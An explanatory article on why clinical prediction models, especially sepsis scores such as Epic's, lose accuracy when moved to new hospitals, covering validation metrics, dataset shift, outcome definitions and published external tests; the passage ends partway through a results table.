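# Why clinical prediction models lose accuracy at new hospitals

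## How a clinical prediction model is built, tested and moved to another hospital

A clinical prediction model is a formula or trained program that turns data about a patient, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results or an X-ray, into a risk score or a diagnosis. Doctors use these models to judge whether a patient has a condition now or will develop it later. Older models are mostly regression formulas with a few inputs, while many newer ones are neural networks. Researchers produce many models, but very few reach routine use. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, report more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease, more than 400 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19.

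A model that performs well at the hospital where it was built often performs worse at the next one. To show why, this section follows an invented score for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, from development to use at another hospital.

### Building the score

Hospital A wants a model that warns staff when a patient on a general ward is about to become septic. Its developers first choose which patients the model will learn from. They might include every adult who spent at least a day on a general ward over three years, but exclude those who already had sepsis on arrival, because a warning would come too late for them.

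Then they define the outcome. No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so the developers need a rule that a computer can apply to old records. They might count a patient as septic if a doctor ordered blood cultures and antibiotics and an organ began to fail within the next two days. The rule gives each patient a label Y, which is 1 for sepsis and 0 for no sepsis. Another reasonable rule would give some of the same patients the opposite label.

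The inputs, X, come from the same records: age, temperature, heart rate, breathing rate, white cell count and lactate (a substance that tends to build up in the blood in severe illness), all as they stood 24 hours after admission. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, point out that a model meant for use before an operation cannot use measurements taken during or after it. They also recommend checking that no input forms part of the outcome's definition. If an antibiotic order were both an input and part of that definition, the score would look better than it is.

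To fit the model, the developers might use logistic regression, which has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + … + βₖXₖ

Here p is the predicted risk and p / (1 − p) is that risk expressed as odds, so a risk of 50% is odds of 1 and a risk of 90% is odds of 9. Each β is how much the logarithm of the odds rises when its input increases by one unit. Software picks the values of α and β that make the recorded outcomes most probable. A neural network replaces the sum with a far more flexible function, but the other steps stay the same.

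The last step is internal validation, which tests the model on patients from the hospitals that supplied the training data. Developers usually set aside a random part of the records for this before fitting the model. Collins and colleagues think this wastes data. They prefer bootstrapping, in which developers rebuild the model hundreds of times on resampled copies of the whole dataset and measure how much testing each model on its own copy overstates its performance. They also object to calling the held-out records "independent", since they come from the same source as the training data.

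### Measuring how well it works

Suppose the developers hold out 100 patients at hospital A, and hospital B later runs the score on 100 of its own. To keep the arithmetic simple, the score has only three possible values and sepsis is much more common than on a real ward. The counts are exact proportions, with no chance variation.

| Predicted risk | Patients at each hospital | With sepsis at A | With sepsis at B |
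|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 7 | 7 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| All | 100 | 26 | 17 |

Discrimination is how well the scores separate patients with the outcome from those without it. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it, counting a tie as half. Hospital A has 26 patients with sepsis and 74 without, which makes 1,924 pairs of one patient from each group. The patient with sepsis scores higher in 1,287 pairs, and the two tie in 550. Counting each tie as half gives 1,562 out of 1,924, or 0.81. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1. What counts as a good AUROC depends on the field. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 may be high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 may be high where prediction is harder.

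A nurse cannot use an AUROC to decide which patients to check, so the hospital also needs a threshold, the score at or above which the system raises an alert. Suppose the system flags every patient with a predicted risk of 50% or more. At hospital A, it flags 30 patients, 19 of whom have sepsis. Sensitivity, the share of patients with sepsis who are flagged, is 19 out of 26, or 73%. Specificity, the share of patients without sepsis who are not flagged, is 63 out of 74, or 85%. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have sepsis, is 19 out of 30, or 63%.

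All three figures depend on the threshold. Flagging only the patients at 90% raises PPV to 90% but lowers sensitivity to 35%. Partly for this reason, Riley and colleagues prefer net benefit, calculated at a threshold agreed with clinicians and patients beforehand. Net benefit weighs the good done by correct alerts against the harm of false ones.

Calibration is a separate matter. It is the match between predicted risks and observed rates, and at hospital A it is perfect: 10% of the patients with a predicted risk of 10% have sepsis, and likewise at 50% and 90%. Real data are never so neat, so statisticians summarise calibration by fitting a second, very small regression to the test patients. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives the standard form:

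log-odds of the actual outcome = a + b × (log-odds predicted by the model)

The calibration slope, b, should be 1. A slope below 1 means that the predictions are too extreme, because high-risk and low-risk patients differ less in actual risk than in predicted risk. Calibration-in-the-large is the estimate of a when b is fixed at 1. It should be 0, and it shows whether the predicted risks are too high or too low overall.

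### Moving it to hospital B

Hospital B now installs the score with the same coefficients and threshold. Hospitals adopt commercial models in much the same way. Epic's health record software, for example, comes with a sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that Epic trains its models on data from a small number of hospitals, and that customers run them either unchanged or after localisation (retraining or adjustment on their own data).

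External validation means testing a model on patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, also use the term for tests on patients from a later period. In both cases, testers run the model unchanged and compare its predictions with the patients' actual outcomes.

At hospital B the scores have the same spread as at A, but the AUROC is 0.69. Sensitivity is 59%, specificity 76% and PPV 33%, so two in three alerts are now false. Half of the patients with a predicted risk of 90% have sepsis, as do a quarter of those with a predicted risk of 50%. Only the 10% group's prediction is still accurate. The calibration slope is exactly 0.5. The actual odds of sepsis at hospital B are a third of the square root of the predicted odds. For example, a predicted risk of 90% is odds of 9. The square root of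 9 is 3, and a third of 3 is 1, which is a risk of 50%.

Every measure got worse in this example, but they don't always worsen together. Riley and colleagues describe a model for death within 30 days of a heart attack, built on 2,188 patients and tested on 38,642 others from the same trial. In the test, the AUROC was 0.81 and the total number of deaths was within about 1% of the prediction, but the calibration slope was 0.72 because predicted risks above 20% were too high. Anyone who checked only the AUROC and the total would have missed this. Riley and colleagues think the model might still be useful because doctors make decisions at risks of about 5% to 10%, where its calibration was very good.

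Models do not always lose accuracy in a new place. Developers with data from many sites can check by building the model repeatedly, each time leaving out one site and testing the model on it. Collins and colleagues describe a covid-19 model tested this way on 74,944 patients from nine regions of the UK. Its AUROC was between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. This was an easier test than most, though, because all nine regions were in one country and dealing with one disease.

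### The premise of a held-out test

In the invented case, Hospital A's developers did nothing wrong, but their test depended on a condition that held at A and that nobody checked at B. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) state explicitly that the test set has to reflect the data found elsewhere. Their networks could identify which hospital system a chest X-ray came from.

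Hospital A's patients come from a joint distribution P(X, Y), which gives the probability of every combination of inputs X and outcome Y. The held-out patients come from the same distribution because the developers picked them at random from the same records, so a good result on them is evidence only about further patients from P(X, Y). Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, use "dataset shift" for a mismatch between the data used to develop a model and the data a hospital runs it on. Since P(X, Y) equals both P(X) × P(Y given X) and P(Y) × P(X given Y), the mismatch can arise from a change in any of these four terms.

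If only P(X) changes, the result is covariate shift. For example, Hospital B has older patients, but an 80-year-old with a given set of test results has the same risk at either hospital. A formula that gives the correct risk for every kind of patient stays calibrated, though its AUROC can change because AUROC depends on how varied the patients are. Few formulas are correct for kinds of patient who were rare in the development data, so calibration can worsen if Hospital B has more of them.

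A change in P(Y) is label shift, or prior shift. Sepsis is rarer at B, but patients with sepsis look just like those at A, and so do patients without it. Bayes' theorem shows what follows:

odds of sepsis given X = [P(X given sepsis) / P(X given no sepsis)] × overall odds of sepsis

The term in brackets stays the same, so every patient's odds change by the same factor. If the overall odds at B are a third of those at A, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has an actual risk of 25%. The AUROC, sensitivity and specificity do not change, but PPV falls and every predicted risk is too high.

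Concept shift is a change in P(Y given X), the risk among patients with the same recorded values, that a different overall rate of disease cannot explain. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026), which deals with cancer recurrence, attributes it to differing standards of care and to factors missing from the dataset, such as genomic alterations. The invented table shows concept shift because the odds of sepsis at B are one ninth of the predicted odds in the top group, one third in the middle group and unchanged in the bottom group, so multiplying the predicted odds by a single number cannot correct all three.

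One remedy for covariate shift gives extra weight to the training patients who most resemble those at the new hospital. *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift* (2021) evaluates this remedy on test patients whose inputs matched the training patients exactly but whose outcomes followed a different relation. The weighting did not recover the lost accuracy, because it corrects for differences in inputs and there were none.

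Differences in how hospitals record data can also change what the model sees, even if the patients and the disease are the same. Suppose hospital B's patients are identical to hospital A's, but A measures lactate in everyone and B only when a doctor is worried. The model then receives a different X. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) calls this "clinical presence shift" and shows that in the recorded data it looks like covariate shift and concept shift combined. Y can change in the same way. Finlayson and colleagues mention competing definitions of sepsis, which vary between hospitals and over time, and payment rules that led to a measurable rise in documented sepsis. A statistician with only hospital B's data would struggle to tell these changes from a real difference in patients, so someone has to find out how the staff there fill in the record.

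### Why this is not overfitting

Overfitting is a different and more familiar reason for disappointing results. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns specific to the patients in its training data. Collins and colleagues demonstrate this with records from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. They repeatedly fitted a model of death within 28 days, using four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise, to subsets of between 200 and 10,000 patients. When they scored each model on its own training patients, the AUROC in small subsets ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, compared with 0.815 for a model built on all the patients. In very large subsets, the AUROC was barely exaggerated.

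So testing on held-out patients from hospital A reveals overfitting, and training on more patients from A reduces it. Neither step detects or corrects for a change of distribution at another hospital. Even a million more records from A would only give a more precise estimate of how X and Y are related at A.

The two faults can be hard to tell apart using only data from hospital B, because both tend to lower the calibration slope below 1. The slope in held-out patients at hospital A helps to distinguish them. In the invented example, that slope was 1, which rules out overfitting as the cause of the slope of 0.5 at B.

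### Leeds and Copenhagen

An early example of this problem comes from Leeds, where Tim de Dombal and his colleagues built a computer system for patients with acute abdominal pain. It used Bayes' theorem to estimate the probabilities of a short list of diagnoses from a patient's symptoms and signs. In a 1971 trial on 304 new patients, the system was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. In 1976 the group tested it with Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen, where its accuracy was 65%.

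Overfitting is a poor explanation for the fall in accuracy, because the Leeds patients of 1971 were also new to the system. Lea and Jones attribute the fall to the data in a 2024 article, which the blog *A Country Doctor Reads* quotes at length. Pancreatitis took a different form in Copenhagen, possibly because of drinking habits, so the probabilities of each symptom given the disease were inaccurate there. The Leeds data left out patients with salpingitis (an infection of the fallopian tubes) or urinary stones, whom the Danish hospital included. People also described their pain differently, which changed how X was recorded. Lilford's *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning* adds differences in age, sex and referral patterns. Nobody seems to have measured how much each difference contributed.

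Other evidence is consistent with the Copenhagen result. Sutton (1989), in *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, tested a program for the same problem on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. It was 48% to 59% accurate, while the clinicians were 65% accurate. Liu, Wyatt and colleagues (2006), in *Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain*, pooled 32 studies of accuracy. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in a patient with the disease divided by the odds in a patient without it. This ratio was 8.2 times as high in tests on new patients at the place of development as in tests at independent centres (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 14.7), and three times as high when developers evaluated their own tool as when others did. These comparisons are between different tools in different studies, so they cannot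 show how much accuracy any one tool loses when it moves to another hospital.

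## How much accuracy is lost, and how the choice of measure changes the answer

To measure how much accuracy a model loses at new hospitals, researchers need tests of the same model at many hospitals. Epic's tools are a good source of such tests because hundreds of US hospitals run the same scores in the same record software. Patel and colleagues searched for journal articles from January 2018 to August 2025 that tested one of these tools and reported an AUROC. They found 22 studies, covering more than 2.3 million patients. For each tool with at least two studies, they calculated a pooled AUROC, a weighted average of the separate results, and compared it with the figure in Epic's documentation.

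| Epic tool | Studies | Pooled AUROC | Lowest and highest result | Epic's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index (intensive care transfer or death on the ward) | 7 | 0.79 | 0.63 to 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Sepsis Model, version 1 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.54 to 0.72 | 0.76 to 0.83 |
| Unplanned readmission within 30 days | 5 | 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.76 | 0.73 |
| End-of-Life Care Index | 3 | 0.76 | 0.71 to 0.82 | 0.89 |
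| Missed appointments ("no-show") | 2 | 0.62 | 0.58 to 0.65 | 0.77 |

The gaps between the AUROCs Epic reported and those found in outside tests range from almost nothing to about 0.15. The Deterioration Index did about as well as Epic reported. So did a score that predicts death in intensive care, though it had only one outside test, at the Mayo Clinic, where its AUROC was 0.89 compared with Epic's 0.90. The sepsis model did much worse than reported, and all of its outside results fell below Epic's range, which comes from three hospitals.

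### How far the hospitals differed

Patel and colleagues measured the disagreement between results with I², the share of the variation that chance in the sampling of patients cannot explain:

I² = (Q − (k − 1)) / Q

Here k is the number of results, and Q is the sum of their squared distances from the average, each divided by the variance expected from chance alone. If every hospital had the same true AUROC, Q would be close to k − 1 and I² close to 0. For the sepsis model, k is 11 and I² is 99.7%, so Q is about 3,300, compared with about 10 expected from chance alone. I² was at least 93% for all five tools.

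Even modest differences between hospitals can push I² towards 100%, though, because with tens of thousands of patients per hospital there is hardly any chance variation. The Deterioration Index has an I² of 97%, yet 12 of its 15 results lie between 0.77 and 0.85. The range of results is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to switch a tool on. For the sepsis model, it runs from close to guessing to moderate accuracy.

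The sepsis figure also rests on only three studies. Two come from the University of Michigan, including a well-known test from 2021, and their AUROCs were 0.63 and 0.62. The third, a study of nine hospitals in one network, supplied the other nine results and 87% of the patients. Other tests exist, and Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, cite AUROCs for version 1 from 0.47 to 0.83, so at least one test reached Epic's range. Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for the vendor AITRICS, are wary of any single pooled figure for sepsis models in *AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults*, partly because researchers often reuse the same public datasets.

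For readmission, the gap is too small to be strong evidence of lost accuracy. Patel and colleagues list this tool among three that fell short of Epic's reported range, but their AUROC interval is 0.68 to 0.73 and Epic's, from one hospital, is 0.73 to 0.74, so the two meet when rounded to two decimals. The lowest results also come from unusual groups: 467 patients having intravenous antibiotics at home or in a clinic (0.51), cancer patients in Pennsylvania (0.69) and a Swiss hospital (0.69). In general inpatients at four US hospitals, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.76, close to what Epic reported.

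The end-of-life gap is also smaller than it first appears. The index had an AUROC of 0.82 in one study of 215,731 people aged 65 or over. In the other two studies, which covered only 2,154 patients between them, all with cancer, it was 0.73 and 0.71. The pooling method gives studies nearly equal weight when their results differ this much, so the two small studies lowered the average to 0.76. For a hospital planning to use the index on older patients in general, the relevant comparison is between 0.82 and Epic's 0.89.

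Patel and colleagues suggest overfitting, different patients, changes over time and different thresholds as reasons for the shortfalls. Different thresholds cannot explain them, because AUROC does not depend on the threshold. The 22 studies do not provide enough information to separate the effects of the other three, and most did not report calibration. The pooled figures might also overstate accuracy, since researchers may be less inclined to publish poor results.

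An Epic spokesperson, quoted in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, replied that most of the studies tested first-generation models, and that the current sepsis model has built-in localisation and has done well in an independent test at four health systems. The spokesperson added that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise its tools locally. The point about versions is fair, because none of the pooled sepsis results concerns version 2. But more than 100 organisations were still using version 1 in August 2025, while 95 used version 2, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which reports the four-system test. All four systems had also localised the model first, so their results don't show how it performs as supplied.

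### Cardiovascular and radiology models

Cardiology has the largest body of evidence. Wessler, Nelson and colleagues (2021), in *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models*, looked for external validations of 1,382 published models. They found 2,030, but 58% of the models had none. The median AUROC was 0.77 in development and 0.73 in external validation.

Whether that is a big drop depends on how one counts it. It is 0.04 in absolute terms and 5% of the original AUROC. But guessing already gives 0.5, so Wessler and colleagues count only the part above that:

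loss = (development AUROC − test AUROC) / (development AUROC − 0.5)

On this scale, a drop from 0.77 to 0.73 is a 15% loss. The median loss across individual tests was 11%. By the same formula, Epic's Deterioration Index lost 3%, its readmission score 13%, its end-of-life index 33% and its no-show score 56%. The sepsis model lost 42% to 55%, depending on which end of Epic's range is the starting point.

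Overfitting, rather than the move to new data, accounts for some of the cardiovascular loss, because Wessler and colleagues took each model's development AUROC from the data used to build it. Their figure of 81% for tests with a lower AUROC than in development also looks too high. Elsewhere they count 795 declines and 352 results that matched or beat the original, which would make the share 69%. The lower figure fits better with their quartiles, because at least a quarter of the tests showed a gain of 2.7% or more.

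Models lost more accuracy when the new patients were less similar to the original ones. Clinicians graded the similarity of each pair of populations using factors such as the place of recruitment, the treatments and the period. The median loss was 4% for closely related populations, 9% for related ones and 17% for distantly related ones. Results for a single model could also vary widely. In 94 outside tests of the logistic EuroSCORE, which predicts the risks of heart surgery, AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.90.

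A literature review includes only what other people chose to test and publish. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*, Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by testing 104 published models themselves on patient records from clinical trials, in 158 combinations of model and trial. The median AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.64, and the median loss on the scale above was 49%, over four times as large as in the literature.

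About half of that loss came from case mix, meaning how much the patients differ from one another, rather than from wrong predictions. Trials admit patients by strict criteria, so the participants resemble each other and are harder for a model to rank. To measure this effect, Gulati and colleagues calculated what each model's AUROC would have been in the trial patients if all its predicted risks had been exactly right. The fall from the development AUROC to this figure is due to case mix, and any further fall is due to errors in the model. Where the trial patients were similar to the original ones, the median loss was 30%, and about two thirds of it was due to case mix.

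The invented sepsis score from the previous section shows how misleading an AUROC can be. Suppose every patient scored at hospital C gets a predicted risk of 50% or 90%, and these patients have sepsis exactly as often as predicted. Out of 30 patients (20 at 50% and 10 at 90%), 19 have sepsis and 11 do not, which makes 209 pairs. The patient with sepsis scores higher in 90 pairs and ties in 109, so the AUROC is (90 + 54.5) / 209, or 0.69. Hospital B had the same AUROC, even though its 50% and 90% predictions were both far too high.

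A model can rank patients correctly and still lead to poor decisions. Gulati and colleagues also calculated net benefit at thresholds from half to twice the outcome rate. At one or more of these thresholds, each of 91% of the models would have led to worse decisions than treating everyone or treating no one.

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 medical imaging algorithms from studies published between 2015 and April 2021. It compared each algorithm's performance on internal and external data, on a scale from 0 to 1. Performance was lower on external data for 70 algorithms (81%). It fell by at least 0.05 for 42 algorithms and by at least 0.10 for 21. Even if nothing had changed between hospitals, about half of the algorithms would have done slightly worse by chance, so the counts of larger falls are more informative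 than the 81%.

Yu and colleagues did not pool their results because the studies covered different diseases and body parts and used different performance measures. The external datasets were usually smaller than the internal ones, which makes large differences in measured accuracy more likely in either direction. No feature of the studies predicted the size of the drop. Yu and colleagues also advise caution about algorithms that did better on external data, since leaked training data or unrepresentative patients could produce such a result. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025), a review of studies from January 2022 to June 2025, still describes concern about performance at other hospitals as a major barrier to clinical use.

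### Sepsis Watch at Summa Health

Some models keep a high AUROC at new hospitals. In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health, on 205,005 emergency department visits from 2020 and 2021 at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC was between 0.906 and 0.960 at the four sites, far above any pooled result for Epic's sepsis model.

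The same test gave much less impressive figures for the area under the precision-recall curve, from 0.177 to 0.252. Precision is another name for PPV, and recall for sensitivity. To draw the curve, testers lower the threshold step by step and plot PPV against sensitivity. The area under it is roughly the average PPV over all levels of sensitivity. A model that guesses at random gets an area equal to the share of patients who have the outcome. If 2% of patients have sepsis, guessing gives 0.02, so an area of 0.2 is ten times as high.

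Low figures like these can occur with a high AUROC because sepsis is rare. If 20 of 1,000 emergency visits are by patients with sepsis, a threshold with 80% sensitivity and 93% specificity flags 16 of those visits and about 69 (7%) of the other 980. PPV is 16 out of 85, or 19%, so about four in five alerts are false even though the model separates the two groups well. If sepsis were ten times as common, PPV would be about 74% at the same AUROC.

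There are two reasons to be cautious about the contrast with Epic. First, emergency departments treat everything from sprained ankles to septic shock, and such a varied group of patients is easier to rank by risk than patients who are all ill enough to be admitted. Tuttle and colleagues give this explanation for an AUROC of 0.90 that other researchers found for Epic's version 2 in emergency patients. Second, Duke researchers took part in the Summa test. In Wessler and colleagues' review, the loss was about 7 percentage points smaller when a model's authors tested it again in a later article than when outsiders tested it, though the interval (−1 to 16) includes zero.

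### Scoring each stay or each prediction

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for a week gets more than 600 scores. Testers therefore have to decide what counts as one prediction. Tuttle and colleagues compared two definitions on the same patients. They ran version 2 without localisation on 31,951 stays at three hospitals between August and October 2024. The staff did not see the scores. Sepsis developed in 1,049 stays, or 3.3%.

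The usual method gives each stay a single score. For patients who developed sepsis, this is the highest score from the eight hours before it began. For the others, it is the highest score from the whole stay. Across 31,951 stays, the AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, sensitivity was 62%, specificity 87.6% and PPV 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

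The alternative is to evaluate each prediction as the model makes it. Starting two hours after admission, the testers checked each patient once an hour, taking the highest score from the previous two hours and seeing whether sepsis began within the next eight. They calculated an AUROC for each hour of stay, using the patients still in hospital, and then averaged the hourly AUROCs, giving more weight to hours with more patients. This average was 0.62, and PPV was 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. When the testers also silenced the system for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, the AUROC was 0.53.

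The two methods can score the same patient differently. For example, a patient might develop sepsis 20 hours after admission, with hourly risk scores above the alert threshold at hours 2 to 8 and again at hours 18 and 19. Scoring by stay counts one success, because her score was high in the eight hours before sepsis. Scoring by prediction counts seven false alerts at hours 2 to 8, because sepsis was more than eight hours away. It also counts two correct alerts and six missed ones, because all eight checks from hour 12 to hour 19 should have raised an alert.

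Tuttle and colleagues think the per-stay method is biased in the model's favour because it picks the score to evaluate by looking back from the time of sepsis, which no nurse can do. It also ignores early false alerts in patients who later develop sepsis. Patients without sepsis had short stays (median 4.7 hours), so the model had few chances to raise a false alert for them.

Their own figures suggest that these effects are fairly small. In 72% of cases, sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, so at most four hours fell before the eight-hour window, when an early alert could go uncounted. Short stays without sepsis matter only if they are shorter than that window. More than half were, but a quarter lasted over 30 hours. The method is biased against the model for those patients, because they had many more chances of a high score than patients with sepsis did.

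Other tests of version 2 also found a much smaller gap. In the four-system study by Wong and colleagues, the AUROC with a 12-hour horizon was only 0.04 to 0.07 lower per prediction than per stay. Tuttle and colleagues cite another study with the same eight-hour horizon as theirs, where the AUROC was 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction. Both studies tested localised versions of the model, which might have narrowed the gap. But the Tufts AUROC per stay was in the same range as in those studies, so localisation would have had to improve the hourly predictions while making little difference to the per-stay result.

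The hour-by-hour averaging may be part of the explanation. Sepsis is most common soon after arrival, and so are high scores. If testers pool all predictions, a model gains accuracy just by scoring new arrivals higher than patients on their fifth day. Comparing patients only with others at the same hour of their stay removes this advantage. The averaging also gives a lot of weight to later hours, when there are few cases of sepsis and the AUROC is less certain.

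A second possibility is that the 0.62 is not an ordinary AUROC. Tuttle and colleagues state that all the statistics in their graph of hourly results use the threshold of 25. A true AUROC needs no threshold. If they reduced each score to "alert" or "no alert" before calculating it, the result would simply be the average of sensitivity and specificity:

AUROC of a yes-or-no alert = (sensitivity + specificity) / 2

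The four-system study allows a rough check of this formula. At its 12-hour horizon, the sensitivity per prediction was 22% to 42% and the specificity was 94% to 96%. The formula converts those figures to values between 0.59 and 0.69, whereas the AUROCs from the full scores were 0.75 to 0.85. The Tufts figure of 0.62 falls within the lower range. Calculating it this way would explain most of the gap, but the match does not prove that Tuttle and colleagues did so, and their methods section is unclear on this point.

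It would also explain the AUROC of 0.53. Silencing an alert does not change the patient's score, so it can lower the AUROC only if the testers treat silenced checks as low scores. Tuttle and colleagues attribute the fall to early false alerts that block later, correct ones. This can happen. In the imaginary patient, a false alert at hour 11 would have silenced the system until hour 19 and blocked the warning at hour 18. But a correct alert also silences the checks that follow it, even though the nurse has already been warned. Consider a perfect system that alerts once for each patient with sepsis, exactly eight hours ahead, and never for anyone else. If only the check that raised the alert counts as positive, sensitivity is one in eight, specificity is 100%, and the formula gives an AUROC of 0.56. A result of 0.53 is therefore weak evidence that silenced alerts are no better than guessing.

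PPV differs because sepsis occurred in 3.3% of stays but began in a far smaller share of the eight-hour periods within those stays, and a rarer event lowers PPV. The hourly calculation also counts a score that stays high for six hours as six alerts, although a nurse would see only one if the ward's system silences repeats. The relevant measure of staff workload is the number of alerts they receive for each patient they help, which lies somewhere between the two calculations.

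Measured accuracy also depends on how early a warning can come and still count as correct. In the four-system study, 3% to 5% of high scores were followed by sepsis within 12 hours. When Wong and colleagues counted sepsis at any later point in the stay, the share was 13% to 26%.

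## What the model was trained to call sepsis, and when

Every accuracy figure for a sepsis model depends on the rule used to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began. Several rules are reasonable, because sepsis develops over hours, no test marks its start, and staff record only what they measured, ordered and gave. If a hospital tests the model with a different rule from the one the vendor chose, the measured accuracy can fall even on the same patients.

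### Turning a record into a label

The simplest source of sepsis labels is billing records. After a patient goes home, staff assign diagnosis codes to the stay, and a sepsis code can serve as the label. The code covers the whole stay, so it doesn't show when sepsis began. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh says that people bill differently across services and hospitals, and that billing codes alone are probably not an accurate guide to who has sepsis.

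The alternative is a rule that searches the record for signs of infection and signs of organ failure. The sign of infection is usually a doctor's order for blood cultures (tests for bacteria in the blood) and antibiotics. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) compares three such rules. Sepsis-3 is an international consensus definition from 2016, and most researchers use it. SEP-1 is the US Medicare agency's standard for judging hospital quality. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed the third, the Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), to count cases across the country.

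| Rule | Infection | Organ failure | Start of sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Culture and antibiotics | Rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score, which covers six organ systems | First culture or antibiotic |
| SEP-1 | Suspected infection, with two of four signs of inflammation (temperature, pulse, breathing rate, white cell count) | One abnormal result from a list | When inflammation and organ failure are both present |
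| ASE | Blood culture and at least four days of antibiotics | One marked change from a list | Earliest of the culture, the antibiotics and the organ failure |

The lists of organ failures also differ. HMS, a quality programme for Michigan hospitals, compares most laboratory results with the patient's own baseline, as the CDC does. HMS counts kidney failure when creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, doubles from that baseline. A fixed cut-off would also include patients whose kidneys have worked poorly for years, unless someone excludes them.

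Suppose a patient develops a fever and a fast pulse at hour 10 of her stay. At hour 11 a doctor suspects pneumonia and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At hour 15 a blood test shows that her creatinine has risen from 0.9 to 2.1 mg/dL. If she takes antibiotics for four days, she has sepsis under all three rules, starting at hour 11 under Sepsis-3 and ASE and at hour 15 under SEP-1. If a model raises its only alert at hour 13, the alert is correct under SEP-1, with two hours' warning. Under the other two rules it comes two hours after onset and counts as a miss. If the doctor instead stops the antibiotics after two days because the cultures are negative, the patient does not have sepsis under ASE but still does under Sepsis-3.

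Researchers also disagree about when sepsis starts, even under the same definition. With Sepsis-3, some use the time the SOFA score rises, which would be hour 15 in this patient.

Any of these times may differ from the time when a warning would be useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8). By that standard, an alert three hours before the patient met the definition would be four hours late. However, the survey covered only eight cases, and clinicians reading a case for a survey may suspect sepsis sooner than they would on a busy ward.

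Researchers are still working on how to identify the start of sepsis automatically. *Development and validation of an algorithm to identify severe sepsis onset* (2026) presents a program that builds a timeline from vital signs, test results and clinical notes. The developers tested it on 2,030 manually reviewed cases from a Michigan health system.

### What version 1 learned

Epic built version 1 of its sepsis model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model is a penalised logistic regression. It has the same form as hospital A's invented score, but the software chooses the coefficients that maximise

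(fit to the recorded outcomes) − λ × (size of the coefficients)

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which pulls coefficients towards zero to protect against overfitting. The penalty doesn't correct for a poor label, because the formula still fits whatever the label records.

Version 1 was trained on data that labelled patients as having sepsis if they were billed for it. Singh says that Epic set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict whether and when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Any patient whose sepsis nobody noticed or billed for was labelled as not having it, so the model learned to give low scores to similar patients, for whom an alert would be most useful.

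Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* that antibiotic orders were also among the model's inputs. An antibiotic order could therefore help determine the recorded onset time of sepsis and also raise the model's score.

### The Michigan test

The best-known test of version 1 appeared in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues at the University of Michigan applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the CDC's criteria, or if it had a sepsis diagnosis code together with two signs of inflammation and one organ failure within six hours. Their definition therefore also used billing codes, but a code was never enough on its own and never determined the start time.

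By this definition, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold of 6, the results were as follows.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
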